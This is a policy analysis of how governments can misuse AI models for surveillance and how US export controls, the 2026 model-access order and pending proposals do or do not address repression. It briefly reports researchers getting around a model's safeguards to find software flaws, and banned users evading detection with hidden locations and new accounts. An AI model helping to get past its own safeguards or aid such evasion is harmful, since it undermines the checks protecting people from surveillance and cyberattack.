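Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. It isn't clear that soldiers ever used ChatBIT in the field. Another Chinese paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for policing. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but in practice it restricted only users whom Meta could control, and the company could not take back a model that others had downloaded. A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

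OpenAI found a more direct link to surveillance in February 2025, when it banned users who had worked on a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed the tool was for Chinese security forces. OpenAI's investigators believed that it ran on a version of Llama, while its makers used ChatGPT to correct the code. A hosted model can therefore help build a system that runs without it. This also happened later in Mali, where the government eventually ran its surveillance platform locally on other models.

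The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the best hosted models by some months. The gap was smaller on the task that led to the June shutdown. The government had acted on a report that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic then tested other models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws and could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that Fable 5 added no new danger. The test also covered only one narrow task, so it doesn't show that the models are equal, but it does show that the gap depends on what the user wants to do.

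For an agency sorting posts by political sensitivity, using a model some months behind the strongest may hardly matter. The gap matters more for engineering a national interception system, where a stronger model could do the work of programmers the agency doesn't have. Running a large open-weight model also requires expensive chips and people who can maintain it. A Chinese police force has both, but a poorer government may find a monthly subscription to a hosted model much easier.

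### How hosted models compare with spyware

The developer of a hosted model has some powers that spyware companies lack or deny having, but it faces a much larger and less visible set of customers:

| | Commercial spyware | Hosted frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of use | The seller knows the customer but may not see the targets | The developer can see the requests but may not know the customer |
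| Power to withdraw | The seller can end updates and support, after which the spyware gradually fails | The developer can cut off access within hours, but the customer keeps any software and files |
| Number of customers | NSO reported 60 in 2021 | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Generality | The product exists to break into devices | The same model writes tax letters, code and dossiers |
| Substitutes | A few rival vendors, at high prices | Rival hosted models, and open-weight models that anyone can download |

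NSO knew it was selling to Saudi Arabia, but has said it couldn't see whom its customers targeted. Anthropic, by contrast, had an answer naming ten Chinese citizens on its own servers, but had to work out that the person asking was probably connected to the police. Spyware companies can therefore prevent more harm by choosing their customers well, while AI developers have to rely more on what they notice once people are using their models.

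The number of users makes misuse hard to notice. If a developer has 300 million users and its detection system wrongly flags only one in 10,000, investigators will have 30,000 innocent accounts to review along with the guilty ones. NSO, the spyware company, could have assigned several employees to every customer. A careful spyware company might also treat every sale to a security agency as dangerous, but an AI developer can't, because AI models are so general that most police officers who use a chatbot are probably doing ordinary tasks like writing emails.

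The ability to withdraw access to a model is the developer's greatest advantage. Anthropic received the American order of 12 June at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. But this power also gives foreign governments a reason to avoid depending on the product. A ministry that saw American officials switch off two models worldwide might prefer a slightly weaker one on its own servers, whether or not it plans to spy on anyone.

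How much a ban achieves then depends on the available substitutes. If an open-weight model can already do the job, the agency loses only the time it takes to switch. If only the best hosted models can do it, the agency may have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Yet these users had hidden their location and opened new accounts even though free Chinese models were available. OpenAI says it can't determine why the Chinese propagandists it caught chose American AI. The most likely reasons are that the hosted models were better or easier to use, in which case losing access left the users worse off.

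## Government rules on exporting AI

A customer banned by one AI developer can try another, but a government can bar every company under its law from supplying that customer. The United States has this power over most of the world's advanced AI chips and many of the strongest models, and has used it mainly to keep them from China and from hostile armed forces. Its AI export rules depend little on whether a government represses its own people.

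### What a state can control

A frontier model runs on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A state can require a licence to export these chips or to send a copy of a model's weights abroad. It can also restrict hosted access to a model and remote use of chips, where a customer rents chips in another country's data centre.

For years American export law did not restrict remote access to computing power or hosted software. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. Foreigners could use software on an American server as long as they couldn't download the code. A Chinese company that couldn't import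 a chip could therefore generally rent remote access to one in Malaysia.

American officials can refuse an export licence on human rights grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists the protection of human rights among the purposes of export control. Since October 2020, Bureau of Industry and Security policy has also let officials consider whether the buyer could use a product to abuse human rights, for almost any product that needs a licence. This review applies only when another rule already requires a licence, so if an interior ministry can buy a service without one, no official has to ask how the ministry plans to use it.

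### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the rule extended chip export licensing to most countries and added a control on AI model weights that developers don't publish.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could import chips almost freely. About two dozen countries, including China and Russia, could get practically none. Each of the rest could by default import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to the end of 2027, though companies could exceed that limit if they met security standards.

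All eighteen partners were democracies, so the top tier fits the idea that democracies should lead in AI. But the middle tier grouped Switzerland and Poland with Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the rule as meant to spread the benefits of AI while protecting national security and foreign policy interests. Foreign policy can include human rights, but the rule set the same default limit for Poland and Egypt, so it clearly didn't rank countries by how they treat their critics.

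The control on weights might have mattered more for repression. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level that few if any models had reached at the time. An American developer would generally have needed a licence before giving a copy of such a model to a ministry outside the allied group. Nobody can recall a copy once the ministry has it, so any refusal has to come before the transfer.

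The AI Diffusion rule never took full effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

### Promotion abroad and chips for China

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme promoting exports of complete American AI packages, which combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. The order's stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Companies must obey existing export rules, but the order adds no human rights test.

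The administration also reopened part of the Chinese market, though the strongest chips remain banned. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had officials start deciding case by case on applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau, instead of refusing them by default.

The conditions, published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register, cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Sales must not breach the controls on military use, and the Chinese buyer must check its own customers to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

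These conditions don't mention repression, but they could exclude some repressive users. The unauthorised parties include organisations on the Entity List, such as the Xinjiang police bureaus. American rules on military buyers also count national police and intelligence agencies as military. Still, the condition relies on a Chinese company to keep Chinese police off its servers. The company has little reason to do so, and American officials have few ways to check.

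### The terms for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows how these rules work for a friendly autocracy. When Trump visited in May 2025, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes the data centre OpenAI is building. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

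The known conditions are mostly about China and money. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments. The UAE promised to prevent anyone from diverting American technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. The November authorisation required both companies to meet security and reporting standards. None of the announced conditions concerns Emirati critics such as Ahmed Mansoor.

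G42's ties to the Emirati state also make it an odd company to trust with that question. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. In 2020 the Associated Press found that G42 was the only registered shareholder of ToTok, a messaging app that the New York Times, citing American officials, had described as an Emirati spying tool. ToTok's makers denied the spying allegation.

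The Emirati interior ministry could meet every announced condition and still use exported chips for repression. For example, it could rent computing power from G42 and use an open-weight model to rank residents by how critical their posts are. A check for Chinese customers would not flag the ministry. The chips would not count as diverted, because they would still be in the approved building. Security inspectors would be satisfied if the building were well guarded.

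Exports of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, so BIS could use its human rights policy when G42 applies for more. Outsiders can't tell whether it has ever done so, because the 2018 act keeps licence applications confidential. But refusing new chips would leave the ones G42 already has running for years. American cloud companies on the campus could close the ministry's account much faster, if the ministry was their customer and not G42's.

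The deal shows that conditions can change a buyer's conduct, since G42 gave up Huawei equipment to get American technology. The UAE might also accept some limits on surveillance in return for chips. Such limits would be harder to obtain than a change of supplier, because a government can replace a supplier without giving up any power over its critics. They would also be harder to verify, because an inspector can find a Huawei server more easily than a list of dissidents.

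### The June order on access to models

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was the first American export control on access to an AI model. It was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The government can send one without first publishing a general rule.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a power to impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second was the risk that a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground concerns repression. The letter cut off access for every foreign national, whether a Canadian lawyer or a Chinese intelligence officer.

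Mayer Brown's lawyers think the legal basis is novel. BIS had published three opinions treating remote use of software as outside its authority. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it authority over remote access to controlled products, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has challenged the order in court. The outcome also matters for human rights, because BIS would need similar power to stop a secret police force from using a hosted model.

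The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He lifted the remaining controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

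The reporting duty could help counter repression abroad if "malicious activity" includes the kind of state surveillance Anthropic has found on its service. The government would then learn about such cases without waiting for Anthropic to publish them. But the dispute was about hacking, so the duty may well cover only hacking.

### What applies now

In late 2026, no published American rule stops ordinary foreign customers from using the strongest public models. The government has more influence before release. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to let the government review a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The order does not require a licence, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) warns that developers who decline risk a sudden export control. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Constantin's *The White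 House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that by July the administration was telling both OpenAI and Anthropic which companies could have new models.

The White House completed its framework for these reviews in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, writes that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The White House also has a list of "trusted partners" who get models early, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes wide uncertainty about how it works. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett,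 2026) reports that the plan leaves out the cheaper open models, which a repressive agency could run without outside monitoring.

Being a democracy has not guaranteed a country access to American AI. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU in early June, but the EU lost it within days because of the export order, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration values allies by how much they help America win the AI race. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the administration wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them.

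*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models have moved out of open politics and into national security. This makes it harder to protect human rights in practice. Campaigners found the gaps in the EU's surveillance exports by reading a published regulation and asking for the data it required, but they can't do the same with a framework and a list that the White House does not publish.

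### The November rule on remote use

The published rules are clearest on chips. On 16 November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on the remote use of advanced chips, which took effect three days later. A company now needs a licence to supply these chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

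Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Connected data centres count together, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

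The rule responded to suspected evasion through intermediaries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centres with such customers must now identify their end users. BIS also extended its chip licensing requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempted many American-owned buyers.

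In some ways this rule is better designed than the EU's controls on surveillance exports. It covers a customer's parent company, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in another country. It also applies when a chip is transferred or a data centre takes on a new kind of customer, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

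But the rule's test is nationality. Its stated aims are to protect national security and stop companies from getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). A Malaysian data centre can rent any number of chips to a Gulf intelligence service without coming near the threshold. The arms embargoes partly reflect human rights concerns, since the one on China dates from the Tiananmen massacre, but most repressive governments aren't under an embargo.

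BIS could use the same design against repression if it replaced the headquarters test with a list of security agencies that have abused surveillance tools, and required a licence whenever a data centre serves one of them. The list would miss contractors and new agencies, as the Entity List does, but it would be easier to enforce than a rule that required providers to guess what each customer intended.

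The November rule also formally abolished the control on closed model weights. BIS had not enforced that control since May 2025, so little changed immediately. But the United States no longer has a licence requirement specifically for exporting those weights, even though an exported copy is the hardest form of AI to take back.

### Current proposals

Several proposals would add to these rules. The table compares them on five points that decided how well earlier controls worked on surveillance technology:

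| Proposal | User or country? | Intermediaries | Withdrawal | Publication | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Neither, because they assess the model | Duties fall mainly on developers | The government could block a dangerous model | Main provisions concern models, not lists of customers | They regulate developers more than agencies that use AI |
| Manchester Compact | Neither so far | Not among its announced subjects | Not among its announced subjects | Risks and incidents | Possibly, if governments agree |
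| Pall Mall code on spyware | The user's conduct | Yes | Left to each state | Encouraged but voluntary | Yes, but not legally |
| Cloud customer checks proposed in 2024 | The user's identity and activity | Yes, foreign resellers | The government could restrict accounts or countries | Reports go to the government | No |

The newsletter Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the three bills in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could approve a model because it is bad at making weapons, and police could then use it to compile files on journalists.

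The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Victims of deliberate misuse probably couldn't rely on this provision to replace the lawsuits the Supreme Court blocked in the Cisco case, because when a ministry uses a model to find a dissident, the harm comes from the user's intentions.

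Britain wants its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to produce the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its central principle is that humans must stay in control of AI. A secret police force can satisfy that principle if its officers control the AI it uses. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia also belong to the G20, so a strong clause on repression is unlikely. The independent checks could still be useful if they covered how governments use AI as well as how safe the models are.

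The Pall Mall Process comes closest to addressing repression. Britain and France started it in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, and states agreed a code of practice in April 2025. The code covers governments' own use of spyware as well as exports. Its provisions include oversight and help for victims, but they are voluntary. Greece, Italy and Poland joined the process, while Israel, the most important supplier, stayed out. The code doesn't apply to general-purpose AI models, though most of its principles would fit them.

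The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule. The identity checks could help a cloud company recognise a police bureau behind a shell company, but the proposal was aimed at hackers. A dissident might also reasonably fear a system that sends customers' details to a government.

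Two other efforts in Congress concern China. Tang reports that the House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill on remote access, and that some senators want Congress to review licences for selling advanced chips to China. Lawler's bill might do more for human rights than its supporters intend, because if it became law and BIS began requiring licences for remote use, officials could apply the 2020 human rights policy to those licences too.

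### Would restrictions hand the market to China?

The main objection to stricter rules, made by defenders of the UAE deal, is that customers will buy from China instead. The United States would then lose the revenue and whatever influence it had over those customers, and people who criticize them would be no safer.

Some evidence supports this. Chinese companies already sell facial recognition in dozens of countries, and repressive governments often buy from several suppliers at once. Switching AI models is easy because anyone can download China's open-weight ones, and Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer them. Unpredictable American rules make the problem worse, even among democracies. Sobhan reports that after the June shutdown, some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI.

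China has had more difficulty replacing American chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Under the UAE agreement alone, the plan was to export 500,000 American chips a year, each more powerful than Huawei's. China could not have matched that supply then. Huawei has since planned large increases in production, so the gap may have narrowed, but Chinese companies also need those chips.

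In the Megaspeed affair, American officials suspect that Chinese companies were renting American chips in Southeast Asia. If they were, they presumably couldn't get enough equally useful chips from Huawei. Part of the reason may be familiar software, since many developers have built their programs around Nvidia's products. A foreign government choosing a supplier would have the same reason to prefer Nvidia.

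The administration's own conduct also weakens the objection about lost markets. It blocked allies from its strongest models and put new licence requirements on five important markets, although both decisions might send customers to China. It evidently considers some security risks serious enough to justify losing customers. Concern about lost markets therefore can't by itself explain why its rules never mention repression.

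The cost also depends on how much a rule restricts. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on American computing, including $20 million on computing for an agency that monitors critics. Banning sales to the whole country would put the full $1 billion at risk, while banning sales to that agency would risk only $20 million unless the government retaliated by moving all its business elsewhere. That move would be slow and expensive while Chinese chips are in short supply.

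The agency could still run a Chinese open-weight model on other hardware, which would probably be good enough for sorting posts. A narrow refusal would therefore cost American companies little, but it would protect people mainly where the agency needs many advanced chips or the strongest hosted models. The United States can best ask for human rights conditions on those products while China can't supply equivalents.
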